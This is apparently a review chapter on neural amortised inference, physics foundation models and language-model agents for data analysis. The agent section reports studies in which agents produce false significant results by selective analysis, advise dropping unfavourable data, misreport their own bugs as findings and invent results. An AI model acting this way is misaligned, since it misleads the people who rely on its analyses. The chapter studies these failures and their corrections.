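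Tests on whole data sets are harder. Suppose patients on higher doses have lower blood pressure. An analyst may ask whether any link remains among patients of the same age, which is a question of conditional independence. Duong, Hoang and Nguyen (*Amortized Conditional Independence Testing*, 2025) trained a transformer, ACID, on simulated data sets with and without such a link. ACID reads a whole data set and outputs a score. With 100 data points, it missed fewer than 20% of real links, while the older tests missed more than 70%. The false-alarm rates were about the same.

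ACID turns a score into a p-value by comparing it with scores from the training data sets that have no link. This would be sound for the coin, which can be fair in only one way, but two variables can be conditionally independent in infinitely many ways, so ACID's p-values are only right for the mixture of ways that the simulator produces. On the most complicated simulated data, ACID raised a false alarm in about 20% of cases, compared with the 5% that analysts usually allow. The older tests need assumptions too. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that no test of conditional independence for continuous data can limit false alarms in every case and still be good at detecting links.

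ACID reached an AUC of 78% on real measurements of proteins in cells, compared with 74% for the best older test, and took at most a tenth of the time. It had an advantage over the older tests because it was first trained for 500 extra steps on small samples of the same data.

### Confidence intervals and their guarantees

If its assumptions hold, the procedure for a classical 95% confidence interval captures the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. An ideal amortised network guarantees 95% only as an average over all the coins in its simulations, so the middle 95% of its distribution for θ can miss the true value much more often for a particular coin. For example, if a coin lands heads once in a thousand flips, ten flips will almost certainly give no heads. The network's interval then runs from 0.002 to 0.285, which excludes the true value of 0.001. Any heads move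 the interval further up, so it is wrong every time for this coin. The classical exact interval after no heads runs from 0 to 0.31, which includes the true value.

Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, change the training to address this problem. Their program simulates many data sets from each process, measures coverage for each one separately, and penalises a network whose intervals fail for some processes. In tests on autoregression, their intervals came much closer to equal coverage for every parameter value than those from standard methods did. The result applies only to the processes they simulated.

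*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2026) goes further with TabCon, which gives confidence intervals for an average rather than the range that TabPFN predicts for a new case. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15, an analyst who has measured 100 similar patients knows the average for such patients to within about 3 points, but the next patient could be 29 points away from it.

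TabCon starts with TabPFN-3's estimate of the average and predicts the distribution of that estimate's error from the data. It learns to do this from simulations, where the true average is known and the error can be calculated. TabCon is a small mixture of experts. One expert trains on all the simulated processes, a second mainly on those where the first one's intervals are too narrow, and a third mainly on those where they are too wide. A router combines at most two of them for each data set. Ye and colleagues trained the router with a reward that favours short intervals and heavily penalises low coverage.

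The table shows how often intervals meant to contain the true average 95% of the time did so, with their mean length in brackets. The bootstrap refits a model to random resamples of the data and measures how much the estimate varies.

| Method | Processes seen in training | New processes | Stress tests | Real inputs, simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 86.5% (8.57) | 68.1% (2.54) | 76.7% (6.93) | 53.8% (78.03) |
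| TabPFN-3 prediction range | 97.9% (4.03) | 97.0% (2.18) | 99.0% (3.21) | 99.5% (2.65) |
| Bootstrap with TabPFN-3 | 59.4% (0.92) | 68.2% (0.81) | 69.7% (0.67) | 73.3% (0.41) |
| TabCon | 95.5% (2.68) | 95.3% (1.93) | 95.6% (1.86) | 96.5% (1.07) |

TabCon's coverage was closest to 95% in every setting, and it took about 0.2 seconds, compared with about 11 for the bootstrap. The bootstrap is a weak comparison, because Ye and colleagues ran it with only 50 resamples. The figures are averages over many data sets, although coverage stayed above 94% on each of the ten stress-test processes. The last column uses real inputs but simulated outcomes, because nobody knows the true average behind real outcomes, so TabCon's coverage on entirely real data is unknown. Ye and colleagues prove that their intervals have exactly the right coverage if the error distribution is known, but TabCon has to estimate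 that distribution.

An analyst can sometimes keep a classical guarantee by using the network for only part of a test. If patients were randomly assigned to the new drug or the old one, she can use any network to score the difference between the two groups, then shuffle the drug labels thousands of times and score each shuffled version. If every patient would do equally well on either drug, the real score will be among the top 5% at most about 5% of the time, however bad the network is. A poor network only makes the test less likely to detect a real difference. The shuffling requires thousands of passes through the network, which loses much of the speed of amortised inference.

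TabPFN works on many kinds of table but mainly makes predictions, while Simformer handles many questions about a single simulated model. ACID and TabCon each do one kind of inference. Ye and colleagues call it an open question whether a unified foundation model could also do hypothesis testing and other inference tasks. Developers would need simulations with known answers to every kind of question, and a suitable training signal for each. Log loss was not enough for confidence intervals, so Ye and colleagues had to reward coverage directly.

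## Can one model simulate many physical systems?

The networks in the previous section learned from simulated data sets that took almost no computation to produce, but simulating a physical system can take far more. *Application of PDE emulators for a multi-material, multi-physics simulation problem* (Oyen, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of an explosion that deforms layers of metal and plastic. One run takes about 45 minutes on 224 processor cores, and an engineer comparing designs may need thousands of runs. A surrogate is a learned model that imitates a simulator with less computation. Most surrogates imitate one system, but researchers have begun to train single networks on many.

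### From equations to learned simulators

A partial differential equation relates how a quantity changes over time to how it varies across space. For heat in a thin rod, the equation is

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the temperature at position x and time t, and α measures how fast heat spreads through the material. A point cooler than the average of its neighbours warms up, and a hotter one cools down.

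A numerical simulator, or solver, divides the rod into points and time into small steps. At each step, a simple solver changes the temperature of every point by

r × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × the point itself),

where r = αΔt/Δx², Δt is the length of a step and Δx is the distance between points. Suppose r is 0.25 and every point is at 20 degrees except one at 100. After one step, the hot point has dropped to 60 and its two neighbours have risen to 40. After another, the five central temperatures are 25, 40, 50, 40 and 25. The total heat is the same throughout. This method becomes unstable if r exceeds 0.5, so halving the distance between points means taking steps a quarter as long, which makes eight times as much work. In three dimensions it makes 32 times as much.

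A surrogate learns from recorded solver runs. It predicts the next recorded state, or frame, from the current one, then uses that prediction as its next input. The surrogate can save a lot of time because it takes longer steps than the solver. In one widely used data set, consecutive frames are 625 solver steps apart. But any error in a prediction carries over into the next input. If every prediction adds an error of 0.1% and enlarges the existing error by 5%, the total error is 1.3% after 10 predictions and 261% after 100. Heat conduction tends to smooth errors out, whereas turbulence and weather enlarge them.

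### One network for many systems

A rod with one hot point looks the same in a single frame whether it is copper or wood, but the two materials conduct heat at very different rates. A second frame shows how fast the heat spreads. If the hot point is 80 degrees above its neighbours and they warm by 20 degrees in one step, r is 20/80, or 0.25. Many general models therefore take several recent frames as input and infer the physics from them, a form of in-context learning.

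Another option is to describe the system to the network. *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues, 2025) presents PDE-FM, an IBM model that receives numbers for boundary conditions and material properties and uses them to rescale its internal values. One data set may record temperature and velocity and another density and magnetic field, so a small adapter for each data set combines its fields into a common number of channels, and a second adapter converts the output back. The developers also resize the data to standard grids. PDE-FM had the lowest error on six of twelve data sets.

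Walrus, which McCabe and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is among the strongest of these models. It has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 19 kinds of system, from acoustics and ordinary fluids to plasma physics and astrophysics. An encoder condenses each frame into a coarse grid, transformer layers compare places within a frame and the same place across frames, and a decoder turns the result back into physical fields. The full version takes in six frames and predicts the change from the last one to the next.

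Walrus divides every field by its typical magnitude, so a faint sound and a strong shock wave reach the network on a similar scale. It also randomly shifts each input by a few pixels and shifts the output back, which stops errors tied to the network's grid from building up in the same places.

### Walrus against specialists

Park, Koric and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, fine-tuned Walrus and three other foundation models on seven systems, and trained two standard surrogates from scratch on the same numbers of simulations. The Fourier neural operator (FNO), which represents a field as a sum of waves and learns how to change them, was usually the stronger of these two specialists. The table shows errors over long runs of 46 or 91 frames on six of the systems. Predicting the field's average value everywhere would give an error of about 1. The last two columns use 32 training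 simulations for the first system and 64 for the others.

| System | FNO, 1 simulation | Walrus, 1 simulation | FNO, 32 or 64 | Walrus, 32 or 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and moving structure | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Flow past a cylinder | 3.14 | 1.30 | 0.015 | 0.57 |
| Flow past a controlled cylinder | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Flow past an aerofoil | 2.45 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
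| Reacting chemicals | 1.33 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Incompressible flow | 1.15 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Walrus was ahead in eleven of the twelve comparisons. On the reacting chemicals, it did better after one training simulation than FNO did after 64. But with 64 simulations of flow past a cylinder, FNO's error was almost 40 times smaller than Walrus's. Walrus predicted the early part of those runs well, with an error of 0.036 over 11 frames, but its later predictions were inaccurate.

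Many of the lowest errors are still too high for a useful simulator. Park and colleagues trained 144 surrogates on these six systems, across all models and amounts of data. Of these, 104 had an error below 1 over the 11 early frames, but only 53 did over the full run. The highest error, from a fine-tuned foundation model, was about a trillion.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Walrus has about 13 times as many weights as FNO, and its final version was selected by testing over several steps, whereas FNO's was selected by testing over only one. Both specialists are standard designs that nobody had adapted to these systems.

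The fine-tuning method also matters. *Kastor* (Couairon, Jacq et al., 2026) started from Walrus's pretrained weights and reduced forecasting error by an average of 42.9% compared with Walrus's standard fine-tuning. Part of the improvement came from predicting only every fourth frame and using a smaller network to fill in the three between. Reaching frame 32 then takes 8 predictions, each feeding into the next, instead of 32. But longer steps are harder to predict, and two of the ten systems did better with single steps.

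### When broad pretraining helps

For the seventh system, in which a shock wave mixes gases, Park and colleagues trained on up to 1,024 simulations. FNO had a lower error than Walrus at every amount of data, even with a single simulation (0.27 against 0.39). Walrus took shorter steps and so had to make twice as many predictions, which may explain some of the difference. Poseidon, another foundation model, had a lower error than FNO from 16 simulations onwards, though the gap was small with 1,024 (0.096 against 0.105). Poseidon was pretrained on fluid simulations from the same collection as this test, so pretraining on related physics may have mattered more than pretraining on a wide range of physics.

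*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled test. It compared pretrained and untrained versions of five architectures, matched for size, on eight equations. The five did not include Walrus. Pretraining raised the error in 15 of the 40 architecture-equation pairs. The models also performed poorly when a system changed much faster or slower between frames than in training, and in the hardest cases their errors were seven to eight times as high as under familiar conditions.

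Specialists can also benefit from related physics. *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge* (2026) reports that surrogates made smaller errors when half of their simulation compute went to a simplified form of the target equation than when all of it went to the full equation. The split approach used the same total compute or less.

If an engineer knows the equation, training can use it directly. For the rod, a program can check without running a solver whether the predicted temperatures satisfy the heat equation. Medvedev, Armbruster and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models for Partial Differential Equations*, fine-tuned Poseidon this way on an equation that describes, among other things, the steady temperature around heat sources. Its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary fine-tuning on solved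 examples. When solved examples were scarce, combining both kinds of training worked best on unfamiliar shapes of heat source.

### Can a model skip fine-tuning?

In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2026), Wiesner, Gray and colleagues argue that a physics model should work on a new system straight away, as a chatbot does on a new request. Their model, GPhyT, takes four frames as input. They varied the time between frames during training, so the network had to infer the speed of events from the frames. They tested it on boundaries and physics absent from its training, including supersonic flow past an obstacle.

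In Wiesner and colleagues' comparison, GPhyT was the only model whose typical error on the new systems stayed below the error from predicting the average value throughout all 24 steps. That is a low standard for a simulator. The researchers say that none of the models they tested makes high-fidelity predictions, and that accuracy and stability would have to improve by orders of magnitude for practical engineering.

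Park and colleagues' results also favour fine-tuning. They gave VICON, a smaller model with fixed weights, nine examples from the run it had to continue. Its error over the full run was above 1 on all six systems. Walrus did better than VICON on four of them after fine-tuning on just one simulation.

### What fine-tuning erases

Fine-tuning can also damage what the model learned before. Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in Time*, trained Walrus on simulated water flowing past a cylinder and then on camera measurements of the real flow. After 20 passes through the simulated data, they tested it on ten of its original data sets. Its one-step error had risen by only 7% on magnetised fluids, but it had risen to 35 times its earlier value on one set of sound waves, where it had started near zero. The largest absolute increase was on sound travelling through a maze, where the error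 rose from 0.04 to 0.40.

Two measurements taken before fine-tuning accounted for 82% of the variation in absolute loss across the ten data sets. They were how much a system changes from frame to frame and how closely the network's internal representation of it resembled that of the cylinder flow. Loss was greater for systems whose representations overlapped more with that of the new task, so the overlap that makes pretraining useful may also make the network more likely to lose what it learned earlier.

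Training on the real flow then raised the error on the simulated cylinder from 0.045 to 0.377. When simulated examples made up 1% of this training, the error stayed below 0.13, and the model still adapted to the real measurements. Mian and colleagues used this remedy for the cylinder simulations, not for the original data sets. An owner can avoid the problem by keeping the original weights and fine-tuning a separate copy for each system, but this produces a set of specialised models with a common origin.

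### Weather

The weather model Aurora also serves as the base for several specialised models. According to *GCMagicc v1* (2026), Aurora's developers pretrained it on six collections of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned versions for air quality, ocean waves and tropical cyclone paths. *Apeliotes* (2026) reports that Aurora outperforms traditional methods on those three tasks while using much less computing. But Aurora's standard surface forecast leaves out rain, so broad training doesn't guarantee that a model provides every quantity a user wants.

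The standard version also gives only one forecast, whereas weather agencies run many slightly different ones to judge how likely a storm is. *Xaurora* (Walt, Kofinas et al., 2026) turned a small version of Aurora into a model that produces sets of forecasts like these. The model was nearly as accurate as the best operational systems, both numerical and learned. It also beat the other non-operational Aurora models on most variables and forecast lengths, with about a tenth as many weights. A 15-day forecast takes 7 minutes on one GPU. General pretraining therefore makes it possible to build a forecaster with little additional compute that is only slightly less accurate than the best dedicated systems.

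As with the fluid models, the length of the time step affects how long a forecast remains realistic. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) tested small Aurora models trained from scratch. One that advanced 6 hours per step lost the seasonal cycle in surface temperature after 381 days, while one that advanced 24 hours per step kept it for more than four years.

### When to keep the solver

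Oyen and colleagues' simulated explosion is a hard test for a general model. It involves six materials, and each frame has about 27 times as many points as the usual pretraining data. The model must predict 100 frames from the initial state. Two specialised diffusion models, trained from scratch on 3,834 simulations, did well, especially the larger one. The foundation models were fine-tuned on 38 simulations, and most did badly. Thin layers of material sometimes vanished from their predictions, and Poseidon's output stopped changing after a few frames. The best foundation model, SPUS, gave reasonable predictions, but they were less accurate than the diffusion models'. The diffusion models had about 100 times as much data from the target problem, so the result doesn't show that they would do better with equal data.

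The costs differed as much as the accuracy.

| Model | Solver runs needed for training | GPU-hours of training | GPU time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger diffusion model | 3,834 | 910 | 33 minutes |
| SPUS, fine-tuned | 38 | 184 | 1.1 seconds |

The solver takes 45 minutes, but it runs on two large processor nodes rather than one GPU. An engineer who needs fewer than 3,834 runs would therefore do better to use the solver than to generate training data for the diffusion model. The solver also conserves mass, just as the rod calculation conserves heat, whereas a smaller diffusion model gradually lost some of the copper.

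Walrus would also be difficult to use here because it needs several frames from a solver before it can start. Little of interest happens in this explosion until about frame 40, and Oyen and colleagues see little benefit in stopping a solver that is already running. SPUS needs only the initial state, so an engineer could use it to screen thousands of designs and then run the solver on the most promising.

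## Can a language-model agent carry out a whole data analysis?

A language-model agent can choose a tool for each step of an analysis, as an engineer does when screening designs with a surrogate and then checking the best ones with a solver. The agent does this by writing code that calls a statistics package, a simulator or a model such as TabPFN. The general model has to choose which calculation to run and interpret the result, but unlike the networks in the last two sections, it doesn't have to learn to do the statistics itself.

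### One test, step by step

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER, an agent system that tests hypotheses written in ordinary language. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists test a theory by trying to refute its consequences. Nobody can directly check a statement such as "gene A regulates protein B", so one agent proposes a measurable consequence and a second writes and runs code to test it.

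The table shows how one of these tests proceeded, which checks whether genetic variants near a gene called MAK16 have more known links to immune traits than variants elsewhere.

| Step | What does it |
|---|---|
| Propose the test and the data to use | Language model |
| Define which traits count as immune-related | Language model |
| Find the gene and the variants within 100,000 DNA letters of it | Data-handling software |
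| Look up published links between these variants and immune traits | Data-handling software |
| Count the links in 500 random regions of the same length | Ordinary program |
| Calculate how often a random region has at least as many links (the p-value) | Ordinary program |
| Combine the p-value with earlier ones and decide whether to stop | Fixed formula |

The language model also writes the code for the middle steps and fixes any code that fails. The model's choices affect the p-value even when the software calculates correctly. For example, the number of links depends on whether it classifies asthma as an immune trait.

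### Combining tests without extra false alarms

One test is rarely enough, but running several and stopping at the first success produces extra false alarms, as with the analyst's 20 groups of patients. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value,

e = κ p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed rate of false positives. Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so the product had to reach 10.

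This works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that there is no effect. Someone starts with £1, and each e-value multiplies the stake. If the null hypothesis is true, every bet is fair or worse, so the expected stake never exceeds £1. The chance of finishing with £10 or more is then at most 10%, because a larger chance would make the expected stake more than £1. Choosing when to stop doesn't raise this limit, provided the decision depends only on the results so far.

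POPPER ran four tests of the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The published figures correspond to κ = 0.5.

| Consequence tested | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70's protein physically interacts with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70's activity rises and falls with that of genes in the pathway | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
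| Variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the pathway's | Test failed to run | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare variants in ZAP70 go with related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The final product fits only if the system counted the failed test as a p-value of 1, which is a cautious choice. The method's flexibility makes it less sensitive. With κ = 0.5, a single test needs p ≤ 0.0025 to be enough by itself, whereas an ordinary test at the same level needs only p ≤ 0.1.

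The guarantee requires the design agent to choose each test without looking at the data that test will use, so the agent sees only the names and descriptions of tables and columns. It also requires every consequence to follow from the hypothesis, so if ZAP70 has nothing to do with interleukin-2, the null hypothesis of each test must be true. A second language model therefore rates the relevance of each proposed test and rejects those with low ratings.

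The ZAP70 example shows how hard this condition is to meet. Two genes may be active in the same tissues just because immune cells use both, even if neither regulates the other. Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of real data, which also removes such correlations. Their measured error rates therefore don't cover this kind of mistake.

### What POPPER's results show about the division of labour

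Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, which has 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on genes that might regulate interleukin-2 or another immune signal. The table gives the results for DiscoveryBench and interleukin-2 as percentages. The target for false positives was 10%.

| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | True hypotheses accepted, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | True hypotheses accepted, interleukin-2 |
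|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 7.8 | 38.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| POPPER with Fisher's older way of combining p-values | 31.1 | 74.1 | 26.4 | 80.0 |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4 | 61.0 | 34.0 | 89.7 |
| POPPER with a language model judging the evidence | 15.2 | 42.8 | 1.6 | 18.5 |
| POPPER | 10.3 | 63.8 | 8.2 | 58.0 |

The fourth row is the most directly relevant to whether a general model should replace specialised methods. In that version, a language model estimated how strongly each result favoured the hypothesis, instead of the e-value formula. Its estimates were too lenient on DiscoveryBench and so strict on interleukin-2 that it missed most true hypotheses. The formula did better on both. POPPER's success is poor evidence that one network can do everything, because the general model plans and interprets while standard software and a formula do most of the calculating.

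The general-purpose language model still limits the whole system. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, the same procedure accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Huang and colleagues classified POPPER's failures and found that 36% came from misread p-values, 28% from weak test designs and 17% from tests that didn't follow from the hypothesis. Only 9% came from incorrect implementation.

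Nine computational biologists who had doctorates or were working towards one also tested interleukin-2 hypotheses. POPPER's error rate and its rate of detecting true effects were close to theirs, although a comparison with so few people could easily miss a real difference. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

### Newer benchmarks

POPPER used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its main results, and models have improved greatly since. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which contains 70 research workflows that experts in several sciences wrote and reviewed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports November 2026 scores of 74.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 64.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

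In AA-AnalystAgent, a model uses real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's newest model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. This is a demanding measure, because a model with a 91% chance of answering any question correctly on each independent attempt would score about the same.

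Agents can also repeat a published analysis, if the publication describes it fully. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) to reproduce 72 coefficients from a study of immigration and support for welfare. Both matched every coefficient when they had the original code. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code matched under 1% exactly and got the direction and statistical significance right for 69%, while Codex managed 1.1% and 78%. Some of the missing details were small but necessary, such as how the researchers had treated an income of 999,996, which meant "no answer".

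### Work with and without a score

Two recent evaluations of research ability seem to disagree. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tested six models in November on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A month earlier, Jaffe and Sherburn (*TasteVal*, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

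TasteVal has eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test describes experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them. Every model and person uses the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions. Efficiency is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

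In TasteVal, the researcher gets a score on held-out data after every experiment, so it can soon tell when an idea is bad. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. Epoch's tasks often lack such a score. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra planned a pilot experiment but set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In TasteVal, a mistake like that would probably have lowered the score and prompted another attempt.

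The standards also differ, so a model can improve a metric faster than an expert and still write a report that a manager would send back. In the earlier round, the leading models met 65% of Epoch's criteria and did better on well-defined coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement.

Data analysis includes both kinds of work. The analyst with 2,000 blood-pressure patients can score a forecast much as in TasteVal, but she has no such score for a hypothesis test. The test does produce a p-value, but the test becomes meaningless if the agent treats a low p-value as success.

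### When agents search for a significant result

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling, defensible finding. A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate was 98%. The agents sometimes corrected for having run several tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data.

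The request for a "compelling" finding encouraged this, but people make similar requests at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. Some asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. In several sessions the agent recommended techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The operators now audit finished sessions for this.

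The evidence is mixed on whether merely stating a belief has the same effect. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 that they held one of two opposing views, then asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and reported one. On the effect of immigration on support for welfare, the gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real effect. The groups' results were nearly identical at first and diverged as the agents chose what to try next. The agents' choice of which model to report widened the gap further.

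Alizadeh and colleagues used the same survey series and found that telling agents to believe that immigration reduces support barely changed their average estimates. They averaged the estimates from every statistical model an agent fitted, so a biased choice of one final model would have little effect on the average. But the agents' verdicts barely changed either, so the disagreement may also come from the use of different AI models or from Miao and colleagues' requirement to fit 100 statistical models.

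An explicit request had a much larger effect on Claude Code. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that declared support rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, although the agent's estimates hardly changed. Many of these runs had no stated rule for what would count as support. The number of Codex runs that declared support rose only from 3 to 5.

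Reviewers may not notice selective reporting, because each analysis can look reasonable by itself. In Miao and colleagues' study, 86% of the reports passed a check by another AI model. Most human reviewers found no major error in 31 of the 40 reports they examined.

Agents don't always favour the more exciting result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents as they produced two research papers. The agents began with more marketable claims but abandoned them for negative results. Seven of the eleven people asked had expected the agent to cherry-pick or search for significance.

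### How much conclusions vary between runs

Even without pressure, a single run can mislead. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found different results from the same task, data and settings, though it tested only one task and gave the models no chance to revise their code. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three data sets. They specified exactly which quantity to estimate, but runs still often led to different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. The share of supportive conclusions was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the data set, when the instructions most strongly encouraged a search for support than when they were most sceptical. Some pilot runs invented results or recalled published ones, so the researchers added an automated audit, which rejected a third of the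 runs in the main study.

Human analysts disagree too. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found that 86% of agent analyses and 76% of human ones concluded that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agents' conclusions fell into two tight clusters, one moderately supporting the claim and the other weakly rejecting it, while the human conclusions were more evenly spread.

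Agents' analyses are cheap enough to repeat many times, which makes this variation easier to measure. One analysis in Miao and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. They found that 13.5% of the human analyses of immigration gave results in the most extreme 5% of those expected from reasonable analyses. The m-value depends on which analyses count as reasonable, and a fixed list of options can leave out important ones. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs didn't fit their list, and that one such decision changed a conclusion.

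Gunsilius and colleagues instead rerun the agent on subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Let λ be how often it does so when the result looks at least as favourable as the original, divided by how often it does so overall. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a p-value of p or lower, given that the agent chose this analysis, is

λ × p.

If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, λ was nearly 2 for GPT-6.1-Sol, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time and so needed no correction. In simulations, the correction reduced the false-positive rate to about 5%. It requires many extra runs, and it can't account for a person who keeps rewording the request until a significant result appears.

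## Is it better to build one general model or to combine specialists?

POPPER divides data analysis between a general model, which plans the tests, and specialised programs, which do most of the calculation. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of division will last. Some expect specialists to remain better at their own tasks, while others expect one general learner to take over their work. Still others expect general ability to come from many specialised agents working together.

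### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the most capable AI systems will be specialised. Their main argument is that a developer who spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a rival who puts the same amount into a few tasks will do better on those. They doubt that one system for both protein folding and folding laundry would match a specialist at either.

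The argument is sound for infinitely many unrelated tasks, but a finite list of related tasks can share much of the learning. In the earlier example based on Baxter's formula, a developer with 20,000 examples could train one specialist or cover all 100 tasks. If the tasks had no useful features in common, the same examples would be enough for only one task.

Goldfeder and colleagues make their prediction hard to test by allowing one exception. They accept that a general system might match a specialist if it specialises internally, for example by sending different inputs to different sub-networks. If a mixture-of-experts model beat AlphaFold at predicting protein structure, the model's developers would call it a win for a general model, but Goldfeder and colleagues could attribute the result to specialisation.

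They also argue that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution shaped people for survival, and they are poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. LeCun had said much the same on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the reply from Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every computable environment. He called brains general because their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he was more struck by people's invention of chess than by their imperfect play.

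Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited. They think people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Neither argument settles much. Being able to learn anything in theory is a weak requirement. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes a similar point about neural networks. They can approximate any function, but so can a histogram, which divides the inputs into boxes and records a value for each. The fraction of possible problems a system can learn is a poor measure too, because almost all possible problems have no pattern to find. Failing to learn them doesn't matter in practice, and specialists can't learn most of them either.

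### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could learn useful tasks that they can't. The researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, because a list of skills to test would never be complete.

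This measure needs more detail before anyone can use it. Speed could be measured in examples or in computing time, and a system that needs only ten examples might still take a week of computing. Average speed also depends on which tasks count, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful.

The measure may also favour general models more than Goldfeder and colleagues intend, because broad training often makes later learning faster. The physics model Walrus learned to simulate reacting chemicals better from one example than a specialist did from 64. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend acquiring general knowledge first through self-supervised learning, which trains a model on unlabelled data, for instance by having it predict missing parts. Their proposal is therefore close to fine-tuning a foundation model, though they prefer world models that predict a compact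 summary of a situation to language models that predict the next token.

One of their objections to language models is that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

When e is 0.01%, an answer of 100,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. An agent can recover if it runs its code, reads the error message and tries again, or if it works with a proof checker.

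### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for general methods is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are eventually the most effective by a large margin. When computing power is fixed, researchers can improve a program mainly by building in their knowledge of the subject. As computing becomes cheaper, methods that can use more of it overtake those programs.

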